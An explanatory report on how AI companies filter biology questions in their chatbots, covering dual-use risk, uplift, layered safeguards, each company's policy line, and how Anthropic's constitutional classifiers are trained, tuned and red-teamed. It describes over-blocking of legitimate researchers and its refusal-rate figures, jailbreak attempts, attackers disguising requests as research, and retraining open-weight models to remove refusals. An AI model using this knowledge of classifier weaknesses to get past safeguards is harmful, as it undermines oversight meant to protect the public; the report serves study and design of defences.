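# How AI companies filter biology questions in their chatbots, how well the filters work, and whether companies should set them alone

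## Why AI companies block some biology questions

A biology filter is any measure an AI company uses to keep its chatbot from answering certain biology questions. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both put such filters on their most capable models because a chatbot that can help a scientist develop a medicine may also be able to help someone develop a weapon. A person who runs into a filter usually sees a refusal or gets an answer from a weaker model than the one they chose. Filters are hard to design in large part because that person could be planning an attack but is far more likely to be a student, a nurse or a virologist.

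### Knowledge with two uses

Knowledge or work is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two harmless examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from work in which scientists isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Someone who heard only the laboratory steps, without the purpose, might well be alarmed. A person with bad intentions can also present a dangerous task as ordinary research, and Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to do this. It is therefore often unclear from a question's wording who is asking and why.

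Chatbots can answer questions on many dual-use subjects, but AI companies single out biology. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) found that every safety policy from a leading AI developer mentioned biological risk, and it gave two reasons for this focus. An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, which most weapons cannot do. Laboratory work has also become cheaper and easier to equip, so getting materials is less of an obstacle to attackers than it once was, and a lack of know-how makes up a larger share of what stands in their way.

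A chatbot might supply know-how. The internet already holds a great deal of biology, but much of it is contradictory or misleading. A good enough model can also help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure, which a web page cannot do. Anthropic nonetheless classes the danger as a low-probability, high-impact scenario and concedes that its staff disagree about how large the risk is. The argument for a filter therefore rests much more on how bad an attack would be than on how likely one is.

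### Uplift, and who receives it

A chatbot's biology comes largely from papers, books and online discussions, so its knowing something dangerous is little evidence that it adds to the danger. The added danger depends on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the AI beyond what they could do with other available sources. Repeating a textbook definition gives almost no uplift, but working out why a beginner's experiment keeps failing might give a lot. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic did not design its first strong biology protections to hide single facts that anyone can look up. The biosecurity experts it consulted had told it that weapons work is slow, demands skill and often fails, so serious help would have to come over many exchanges.

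Uplift is measured against a baseline, and companies use different ones. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes problems with both fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline becomes outdated, while one that is updated every year can make each new model seem to add little, even as the absolute level of help keeps rising. The companies' definitions all rely on the word "significant" or a near-synonym, but the companies have not agreed on how much uplift that means. Information alone also does not give anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials, which is one reason companies run trials with people as well as testing what the model knows.

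The risk also depends heavily on who receives the help. A novice with some scientific schooling might use a chatbot to make a weapon that specialists already know how to make. More people could then carry out an attack, but the worst possible attack would be no worse. An expert might use a chatbot to design a new weapon that nobody has prepared a defence against. Far fewer people could try this, but the harm could be much greater.

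AI companies worried first about novices. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that AI was not yet producing wholly new biological threats and that the company was more concerned about people replicating what experts already knew well (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*). OpenAI called this "novice uplift". By May 2025, novice uplift was also the one danger on which the Forum's member companies fully agreed, and only some of them had set a separate level for help to experts.

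### The layers of protection

Every company uses more than one barrier. The measures below are listed roughly in the order they apply, from building the model to handling particular customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers most of them and their weaknesses.

The earliest safeguard comes before training. The developer can search the enormous body of text a chatbot will learn from, using keyword lists or another AI system, and delete dangerous material. This makes it harder for the model to reproduce that material. But the same passages about pathogens that might help an attacker also help a model assist with vaccines, so heavy deletion removes useful knowledge. A model may also develop a dangerous ability by combining information from texts that each seemed harmless.

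The next step is refusal training, in which the developer trains the chatbot itself to decline certain requests. Staff show the model examples of good behaviour, including both refusals and helpful but harmless answers, then reward it for the kind of response people prefer. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so someone who can retrain the model can undo the refusals. Other users may look for a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model or filter let through what it should block.

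A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads the user's requests, the chatbot's answers or both, and flags those that fall in a blocked category. A company can retrain it without changing the main model. However, it uses extra computing power, can slow down answers, and may misapply its rules.

When a classifier flags a request, the company can refuse it outright or use a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model. Anthropic uses a fallback with Claude Fable 5, which it released in 2026. When the biology classifier flags a request, an older model, Opus 5, replies instead. This still gives a student with an innocent question a decent answer, while limiting how much help someone with worse motives can get.

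Account monitoring tracks behaviour over time, because a long series of odd questions from one account might be significant even if a single one means little. Anthropic can make its monitoring slower and more accurate than its live classifiers because the monitoring doesn't have to finish before the chatbot answers. This means it usually finds a problem after the chatbot has already replied. The company can then suspend the account or use what it has learned to fix the classifier. The Forum points out that it is hard to define a suspicious pattern without intruding on privacy or flagging legitimate researchers.

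Finally, trusted access programmes give vetted people or organisations a model with looser filters. In 2025 Anthropic offered organisations exemptions from some classifiers after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules, and it continued to monitor how they used the exemptions.

Of these measures, data removal, refusal training and safety classifiers (with or without a fallback) are biology filters, because each keeps the chatbot from giving an answer. Account monitoring is not a filter, because it deals with the customer, generally after the chatbot has answered. Trusted access is an exception to these filters.

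Several layers can block more dangerous requests than one, but the benefit depends on whether they miss the same requests. Suppose that two layers each let through one dangerous request in ten. If they fail independently, only one in a hundred gets past both. If the same disguises work on both, the figure stays close to one in ten. The Forum therefore asks for safeguards with "uncorrelated failure modes". This is hard to achieve because a chatbot and its classifier are often similar systems that learned from similar text.

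### When a company switches the protections on

These protections cost money and annoy customers, so companies reserve the strongest for models that seem to need them. Each large developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards. The framework is based on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. Staff test a new model against these thresholds and, if it has crossed one, put the matching safeguards in place before release.

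Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for protections at least as strong as those of 2025, including classifiers, for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain known weapons of catastrophic potential. It has a separate threshold for models that could replace the few world-class specialists needed to design new weapons of this kind. If a model crosses that threshold, the policy extends the protections to a wider range of uses.

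OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the danger along similar lines, and OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach. A model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards against misuse before release. A model is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without human help. OpenAI says it will then halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

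Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a model reaches the critical level when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Google may then release it to the public only after an internal body has reviewed a safety case (a structured argument that the release is safe) and judged the remaining risk acceptable. A lower "tracked" level, added in April 2026, covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

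### The first models to get them

Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework to September 2023, but the company released every model under its ordinary protections until the spring of 2025. While testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its staff saw some improvement on tasks that stand in for weapons work. The model was still well short of the threshold, but Anthropic decided to prepare stronger protections for its next leading model in case they were needed.

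That model was Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025. It did clearly better on the stand-in tasks, and some of the outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it activated the stronger protections as a precaution. These included classifiers that initially dealt only with biological weapons. Another reason for activating them was that Anthropic expected the first version to have faults and wanted to start finding them early.

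OpenAI followed within two months. In June it warned that some of its coming models would probably reach the High level, and on 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. According to Fortune (2025), this was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk. This rating was also a precaution, as the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

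So both companies turned on their strongest protections before they knew that they needed them. That looks reasonable given how slow and uncertain the tests are, but it means that neither launch is evidence that a chatbot had become dangerous. Both companies have treated later flagship models the same way. OpenAI applied the High rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 behind even broader biology classifiers. By contrast, Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, said in July 2026 that the company's models had not yet reached a critical level. Google's chatbot, Gemini, may still refuse some questions, because Google's framework also allows for safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

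### Over-blocking and misses

A filter can make two kinds of error. Over-blocking, or a false positive, happens when it blocks a harmless request, such as a pharmacist's question about a drug's side effects. A miss, or a false negative, happens when it lets through a request it was meant to block. Misses are harder to notice because the people who benefit from them have no reason to complain.

Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. Many classifiers score each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the company chooses the score at which blocking starts. In an invented example, a filter scores 1,000 harmless requests and 10 dangerous ones from 0 to 100. With a cut-off of 80, it might block seven of the dangerous requests and only five of the harmless ones. With a cut-off of 50, it might block nine dangerous requests and 60 harmless ones. The tenth dangerous request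 reads almost exactly like a question about vaccines and scores 20. To catch it, the company has to block everything that scores 20 or more, which could include 400 of the harmless requests. As long as dual-use questions cause the scores of harmless and dangerous requests to overlap, no cut-off can eliminate both errors.

A company can ease this trade-off by improving the classifier or the model itself to better distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and also refused fewer harmless ones. That result covered harmful requests in general, not biology specifically, but it shows that making a model safer does not always mean refusing more harmless requests. For any given filter, though, the company still has to choose how strict to make it.

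How strictly a company filters depends on how much harm it thinks each kind of error does. Blocking a legitimate question wastes somebody's time or leaves them with a worse answer. Missing a dangerous one could in the worst case contribute to a great many deaths, although most misses would presumably cause no harm. Heidecke told reporters in 2025 that even one failure in 100,000 would be too many and that OpenAI needed something near perfection. A company that holds its misses to that standard will block many vaccine researchers if its classifier cannot yet reliably tell them from attackers.

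## Deciding which biology questions to block

Before building a biology filter, a company has to decide which questions it should block. Safety frameworks give little help with this. They set the level of ability at which a model needs safeguards, but a company can agree that its model needs a filter and still not know whether to answer a pharmacology student's question about snake venom. By late 2026, the leading companies had settled such cases in noticeably different ways.

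### Four bands of questions

Biology questions range from harmless to dangerous with no clear dividing line, but they fall roughly into four bands. One band, probably the largest by far, covers everyday health and schoolwork. For example, a parent might ask what a blood test result means, or a pupil might ask how a vaccine prepares the immune system. Textbooks and public health websites also answer these questions, so a chatbot is more convenient but gives hardly any extra help to someone who wants to cause harm.

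Routine professional biology is work with no particular connection to weapons. A technician might ask why a culture of baker's yeast is growing slowly, or a statistician might want help with the results of a trial of blood pressure pills. The third band is dual-use research, such as when a virologist needs to grow a flu virus to test a vaccine against it. The last band is clear weapons work, where someone says they want to make other people ill or asks for something with no other plausible purpose.

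Companies do not all sort questions this way. For one of its tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses only the labels benign, dual-use and severe. The boundaries are unclear however many categories there are. "Why has my culture stopped growing?" is routine if the culture is yeast but dual-use if it is a dangerous virus, and the person asking may not mention the organism until several messages later. The amount of detail also matters. A school lesson might include a general account of how flu viruses change from year to year, but not detailed help with a failing virus experiment.

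### The case for each line

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 biology questions: 9,000 everyday ones, 900 from routine professional work, 99 from dual-use research and one from somebody planning an attack. A filter that allows only everyday questions blocks 1,000 requests to stop one. A filter that also allows routine professional work blocks 100, and one that blocks only clear weapons work blocks only the attacker's question.

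The narrowest filter seems best only if attackers are honest about their purpose. An attacker who poses as a vaccine researcher makes the request look like dual-use research, which that filter allows. Posing as a yeast technician helps less, because an answer about yeast contains little that an attacker needs. The main reason to block questions about routine work is therefore probably to leave a margin for the classifier's mistakes near the edge of dual-use research, rather than to stop attackers who pose as routine researchers.

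A filter that blocks everything beyond everyday biology questions is also easier to build, because the classifier mostly has to recognise a subject, not judge how dangerous a particular experiment is. The company can build it quickly and release the model to everyone who doesn't need it for biology. Anthropic made this argument for the very broad filter it first put on Claude Fable 5, saying it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. But scientists lose the best model for the work where it might do the most good. Anthropic itself thinks biology and medicine are AI's greatest opportunity to help the world.

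Allowing routine professional work but blocking dual-use research fits the idea of uplift better. Refusing to discuss yeast protects almost nobody, whereas practical help with dangerous pathogens could give a would-be attacker know-how they lack. But this boundary is also the hardest to enforce, because the two kinds of work share methods and vocabulary. It also inconveniences people developing vaccines and antiviral drugs, whose work would be needed after an attack.

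A company could instead answer dual-use questions and block only clear weapons work. Nearly everyone who asks about pathogens has a good reason, and a narrow rule is easy to explain to them. The rule suits a model that can't add much to what a trained person already knows. For a stronger model, it depends too much on attackers admitting what they are doing.

A company could also let its model answer every biology question. That is reasonable for a small model that offers no more than a search engine does, but it becomes hard to defend once a model can significantly help someone who wants to cause harm.

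A company can set stricter rules for its strongest model than for a weaker one, or treat a suspicious account differently from an ordinary one. It can also answer a question in general terms but leave out the practical detail. Anthropic and OpenAI both vary their rules, but in different ways.

### Anthropic: a strict line on its strongest public model

Since Anthropic revised its filter in August 2026, Fable 5 has been able to answer everyday questions about lab results and symptoms, teach biology and give health professionals more help with clinical tasks. The filter still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

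Anthropic's filter also blocks some requests that the company considers very likely harmless, as a safety margin. The August revision shrank this margin. Dual-use research is not part of it, and Anthropic intends to block that research.

Anthropic's stated reason is that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious user. It also cites a 2026 US intelligence community assessment that several states probably maintain active chemical or biological weapons programmes. A filter that stops professional research makes most sense if the company fears helping trained people as well as novices who follow a known recipe.

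Yet Anthropic reports in *Made with Fable 5.1* that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters for vetted users, did not reach the threshold that the company's policy sets for models that could replace world-class specialists. Anthropic still kept its restrictions on research biology. The policy requires protections at least as strong as those of 2025, which were aimed at weapons, so the company appears to have exceeded its own minimum. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that version 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have counted as crossing it. If the threshold is that vague, it is little help in deciding where to set the filter.

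Anthropic seems to have kept the main restriction in place in later releases. On 27 August, it told biology and chemistry researchers that they would remain limited to Opus models for now. It was still sending life-science research and development to Opus when it launched Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, says Fable has strong biology safeguards and invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

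The test results published for the new version also indicate that Fable 5.2's filters still block protein design, though Anthropic may have adjusted finer details of the rules. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a protein-design score for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2, and explains that such gaps reflect tasks where Fable's filters intervene. The filters matter much less outside the life sciences. On a broader test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

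Protein design also gives some idea of what ordinary customers are missing. Many medicines work by binding to a target in the body. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to do this, and Anthropic had two outside organisations test them. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that is typical in the field. A drug researcher without special access cannot use Fable for this and gets an Opus model instead.

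How much protection that gives depends on whether Opus stays weaker than Fable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported in August that Opus 5 answered biology questions without a fallback because Anthropic considered it less dangerous in that field. But the Opus models are improving too. On the protein-design test, Anthropic reports a score of 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, between the 79.1% of Mythos 5.1 and the 85.1% of Mythos 5.2. The ability to design medicines is not a measure of the ability to make weapons, so these scores do not show that Opus 5.5 is dangerous. They do show that a newer, less restricted model can match an earlier restricted one at protein design.

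Anthropic seems to have allowed for this by giving Opus 5.5 biology filters of its own. The score's label, "without safeguards", suggests that these filters would interfere with at least some protein design. Anthropic's programme for vetted life scientists also offers Opus and Sonnet models (Sonnet is a smaller type of Claude) with looser biology filters, which implies that the ordinary versions have filters too. So a researcher whom Fable turns away reaches a model that is more permissive but still filtered.

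### OpenAI: a line through dual-use research

OpenAI allows more on its strongest public models. It trains GPT-6 Astra to withhold help with high-risk procedures that are common steps toward a biological weapon, and with dual-use research on dangerous agents. It also counts refusing a benign question as an error, so the model should answer everyday questions and help with most routine laboratory work. The boundary between allowed and blocked questions therefore falls somewhere within dual-use biology.

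Classifiers then block some dual-use help that the model's own training might allow. OpenAI's examples are troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus and scaling up a restricted process. Both are requests for practical laboratory help, so OpenAI's line depends on what the answer would enable someone to do as well as on the topic. A student who asks how respiratory viruses spread is asking about the same subject as the first example, but the answer would not help them carry out an experiment.

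A chatbot can also give a reply between full help and refusal. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes training models to "refuse or safely respond" to harmful requests. A safe response to a dual-use question might explain the general principle but leave out the steps needed to apply it in a laboratory. That may be all a student wanted, but it is almost no use to a virologist with a failing experiment.

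The same question can also get different answers depending on who asks it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra to withhold a wider range of dual-use help from users flagged as potentially high risk. But a scientist's legitimate work on dangerous pathogens may also look alarming. OpenAI acknowledges that acting against accounts is imprecise in a dual-use field, and it may invite a flagged user to apply for trusted access instead of banning them. Even vetted organisations do not get the highest-risk categories of help.

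OpenAI treats its cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High for biological and chemical risk, as it does its most expensive model, and applies safeguards to all of them. Anthropic instead sends blocked questions to a weaker model.

The next generation, released on 17 November, kept broadly the same arrangement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical ability, the same level as before. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with and without its classifiers. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the version with full protections refused every request in a test about evading safety screening, which any company's rules would clearly prohibit. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, but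 an updated version that OpenAI then supplied refused every request. One layer of protection can thus enforce a company's rule while another barely does, and a customer would not notice.

Which company is stricter depends on the user. Anthropic blocks more questions on Fable, its best public model, but the blocked questions go to Opus, which can still give a useful reply. A yeast technician does better with OpenAI, whose strongest model should answer. A virologist with a practical problem may do better with Anthropic, because OpenAI's classifier would stop the answer altogether.

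### Why companies keep the full rules private

Scientists can't look up in advance exactly which questions Anthropic or OpenAI will block. Anthropic describes the classifier constitution behind Fable's filter and says experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, but its account of the August revision doesn't include the rules. OpenAI lists examples of what it blocks but keeps its internal safeguard policies private.

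Companies keep their exact rules secret because an attacker who knew them would know what to avoid. OpenAI has some evidence for this. It reports that when its staff attacked Astra's protections, they found weaknesses more easily because they could read the internal policies and the model's reasoning. But the testers had both kinds of information, so the result does not show how much the rules alone would help an attacker.

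Secrecy also prevents researchers from telling whether a block is a mistake or the policy, and outsiders from checking whether the company applies its rules consistently. A company should be able to publish more of its rules without releasing the full text. For example, it could state that the chatbot may help with animal cell cultures but not give practical help with respiratory viruses. This would save many biologists time and tell an attacker little that they could not learn by testing the chatbot.

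### Google, xAI and Meta

Google's public documents give more detail on when a filter becomes necessary than on what it should block. The critical level in version 3.1 of its framework concerns how much a model as a whole adds to the expected harm. Two engineers could agree that a version of Gemini had reached this level and still disagree about whether it should help a virologist grow a flu virus.

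Google's general rules for the Gemini app are closer to a list of forbidden answers. Under these rules, the chatbot should not enable dangerous activities, for example by giving instructions for building weapons. Read literally, the rules would allow questions about dual-use research, since a vaccine experiment is not a guide to building a weapon. But the wording is too general to show how Gemini handles such questions in practice.

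xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, described a narrower filter. In documents from August 2025, it said that it used filters aimed specifically at biological and chemical weapons, and that it wanted its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. Its target is far looser than the one failure in 100,000 that OpenAI's Heidecke called too many, although the two are not strictly comparable. xAI was setting a pass mark for a test, and Heidecke was describing an ambition for real use.

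Meta has released many of its Llama models as open weights, so anyone can download the trained models and run them. Its 2025 framework focused on whether to release a model at all. Meta would restrict access to a model or stop developing it if it would uniquely enable certain catastrophic outcomes, including some involving biological weapons. Llama's licence terms forbid using the models to make such weapons. Meta also publishes Llama Guard, a safety classifier that other developers can add to their own products. It has a category for weapons that kill indiscriminately, but the category includes no guidance on handling dual-use research.

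These xAI and Meta documents are older than the Anthropic and OpenAI ones, and both companies may since have drawn their lines elsewhere.

### Filters that do not travel with the model

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, have described general safety filters but no detailed biology policy, so a vaccine researcher can learn little about which questions the filters will block. DeepSeek wrote in its 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model that its own chat service checks exchanges against a list of keywords and passes suspicious exchanges to another model for review. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a set of safety classifiers released in 2025, places instructions for making weapons in a broad category for violence.

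A more basic limitation is that DeepSeek's filter runs on DeepSeek's computers, so anyone who downloads R1 and runs it at home gets the model without the keyword list or the reviewer. The same is true of any open-weight model. A safety classifier, account monitoring and a fallback are separate from the model, and they work only if the person running it installs them. A hospital or a software company may well do so, but a person planning an attack will not.

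Refusal training and the removal of dangerous training text still have an effect after someone downloads a model's weights. Retraining can undo the refusals, but restoring the missing knowledge is harder, though a determined user with enough skill and computing power could try to teach it to the model from other texts. A licence that forbids weapons work gives the developer grounds to sue but cannot block the use itself.

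The developer also cannot correct mistakes in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. When Anthropic or OpenAI changes a classifier on its own servers, every customer gets the new version. The important decision about an open-weight model therefore comes before release. In 2025, before releasing its own open-weight models, called gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the training text, then retrained a copy for misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The retrained copy did not reach the High level, and OpenAI released the models.

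Open-weight models also limit what even the strictest filter on Fable or GPT-6 can achieve. If a downloadable model could give the same help, an attacker whom Fable turned away would use that model instead, and the filter would mostly inconvenience honest scientists. The filter is worth having as long as the best closed models can do dangerous things that open ones cannot. A company concerned about uplift should therefore reconsider which questions it blocks when open models improve, as well as when its own do.

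### The policies compared

The table covers the companies' public products and leaves out special access for vetted scientists. The entries for xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based on documents from 2025.

| Company | Line drawn | Method | What the user sees | Is the rule text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Fable) | After everyday health, schooling and clinical questions; professional research blocked | Safety classifiers with a fallback | An answer from an Opus model | Described, but not printed in full |
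| OpenAI (GPT-6 family) | Through dual-use research; stricter for flagged users | Refusal training and safety classifiers | A full answer, a more general one, or a block | Examples only; internal policies private |
| Google (Gemini) | Help with weapons forbidden; treatment of dual-use research unclear | General rules for the app; stronger safeguards tied to the framework | A refusal | General rules only |
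| xAI (Grok) | Aimed at biological and chemical weapons | Topic filters | A refusal | General description |
| Meta (Llama) | Weapons work forbidden | Release decisions, licence terms and an optional classifier | Depends on who runs the model | Licence terms and classifier categories |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Broad safety categories; no detailed biology line | Filter on DeepSeek's own service; optional classifiers from Alibaba | Depends on who runs the model | Broad categories |

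## Building a filter that can tell the questions apart

A company that wants its chatbot to help with yeast but not with a dangerous virus has to turn that policy into software. A list of banned words won't work, because a parent asking about a flu jab and a virologist growing flu in a laboratory use many of the same words, and an attacker can pick different ones. Companies therefore train safety classifiers on many examples of both allowed and forbidden questions.

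Anthropic's method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper in which its own researchers showed how to build a working classifier from a set of written rules without collecting examples by hand.

### From written rules to examples

The rules, called the classifier constitution, list categories of content to allow as well as categories to block. In the paper's chemistry example, the allowed categories include common medicines and school chemistry, and the blocked ones include buying or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues call the allowed list essential for limiting over-blocking. A classifier learns from examples, and if every example that mentions a virus is dangerous, it will tend to flag every mention of a virus.

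Engineers then have a language model write questions in each category and answers to those questions. Each example is already labeled, because the engineers know which category they asked for. An ordinary chatbot would refuse to write the dangerous examples, so Anthropic uses an internal version that never had refusal training, and a second model removes any remaining refusals. To get more examples, the engineers translate and reword the ones they have and add known jailbreak techniques to them. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they mix in harmless text from contractors.

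Suppose a constitution blocks practical help with growing dangerous viruses but allows the same help with yeast. The model might write 500 questions about failed virus cultures and 500 about failed yeast cultures. Because the wording is nearly identical, the classifier can separate the two groups only by the organism. If the company later decides to allow animal cell cultures too, the engineers add a line to the constitution and generate another 500 questions. Anthropic took this approach when it rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's filter in August 2026.

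One weakness is that invented questions may not sound like real ones. A biologist might paste in half a protocol, abbreviate heavily and never name the organism. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), suggests that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

### Training, setting the cut-off and testing

Engineers make the classifier by training an existing language model further on the labelled examples until it scores how likely each text is to be harmful. The 2025 design had two classifiers, one to score the user's request and one to score the chatbot's answer.

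The answer classifier has to check the answer as it is being written, because users expect the text to start appearing at once. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes the cut-off, the answer stops there. With a cut-off of 0.6, an answer whose scores would run 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 stops at the third token, even though the fourth score would have been below the cut-off.

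The live system treats one high score as final, so the training has to prepare the classifier for that. Sharma and colleagues trained it on a weighted average of the current score and the highest score so far. The weight on the highest score started at 0, which kept the early training stable, and rose steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through. From then on, only the highest score counted.

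To set the cut-offs, Sharma and colleagues first decided how much over-blocking they would tolerate. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate for longer conversations. The researchers allowed up to 5% on single questions, and up to five extra percentage points on a set of harmless requests that chatbots tend to refuse. Among the pairs of cut-offs that met these limits, they picked the one that caught the most attacks.

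A company could instead fix the share of attacks it will let through and accept whatever over-blocking follows. Heidecke has said that one failure in 100,000 would be too many, which suggests he leans toward this approach. The two approaches can produce very different products from the same classifier.

Engineers need to test a classifier on attacks that were not in its training data, because it may have memorised those that were. Anthropic held out 5,681 automated attacks that used unfamiliar techniques, and it also paid people to attack an early version. One apparent success in those human tests came from a fault in the software around the classifier, so engineers have to test the whole system. When they find a weakness in the classifier itself, they add examples of it to the training data and retrain. Before switching on a new version, a company can run it on live traffic without affecting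 users and record what it would have blocked.

### What the first version achieved

Anthropic's early version was strong, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. It offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though the true figure could be thousands of hours higher or lower. Nobody got all ten test questions answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six.

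The researchers then built a more practical version from a smaller model, with a much longer list of allowed content. In automated tests, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a chatbot that had only refusal training, and less than 5% of the time once the classifiers were on. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. They increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. Chatbots that Anthropic had instructed to act as classifiers, without special training, did worse on all three measures.

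These figures come from a filter for chemical weapons, though people often cite them for classifiers in general. When the researchers used the improved method with their earlier rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the resulting filter wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. An average over all traffic also hides differences between users. Most never ask about chemistry, and the paper reports a more noticeable increase in refusals among those who do.

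Sharma and colleagues also tested how much each layer contributed, using a sample of the human attacks on the early version. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced that only to about 14%. Adding a classifier on requests reduced it to 2%, and adding another on answers reduced it to 0.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to refusal training, because the participants had been attacking a system that already included it. Still, the results are a good argument for a separate layer, and SecureBio's tests of the early GPT-6.2 Astra also support one.

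### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when dangerous questions are rare. In an invented example, users ask 10 million biology questions, and 10 of them are dangerous. The classifier catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. On average it catches 9.5 of the 10 and blocks about 50,000 harmless questions, so about one flag in 5,000 is right.

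A second check on the flagged questions usually works better than raising the cut-off, which would make the filter miss more of the dangerous questions. If this check keeps 95% of the true flags and only 2% of the false ones, about 9 dangerous questions and 1,000 harmless ones stay flagged. Roughly one flag in 110 is then right, and 49,000 more people get their answers. The filter also misses, on average, about half a dangerous question more than before.

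The second check can also cost much more per question than the first, since it reads only about 50,000 of the 10 million questions. Even at 100 times the cost per question, it would cost half as much in total as the first check.

The 2% figure is realistic only if the second check can sort out the questions that the first could not tell apart, and two similar models with the same training would probably make many of the same mistakes. The second check also can't catch anything the first let through, so the first should err toward flagging too much and leave the second to clear the questions flagged by mistake.

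### Anthropic's cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues adopted this two-stage arrangement mainly to offset the cost of an earlier change. The 2025 answer classifier scored answers without the questions, and some answers look harmless on their own. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with the question. It was harder to beat but cost 50% more to run, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it that passed on only about a tenth of the traffic.

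The last step was to replace that smaller classifier with a linear probe. As a chatbot produces each token, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that engineers have trained to separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Because the chatbot computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little work. In the paper's illustration, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. To keep one odd word from setting off the probe, the researchers trained it on its average score over 16 tokens in a row.

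In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange, and the separate classifier runs only when that score is high enough. The final score is 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's. The combination beat either one alone and a pair of separate classifiers, probably because the probe and the classifier made less similar errors than two classifiers did. The Frontier Model Forum asks for this difference in errors between layered safeguards.

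The paper compares four designs. A serious weakness here means an attack that got more than five of the eight test questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
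| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
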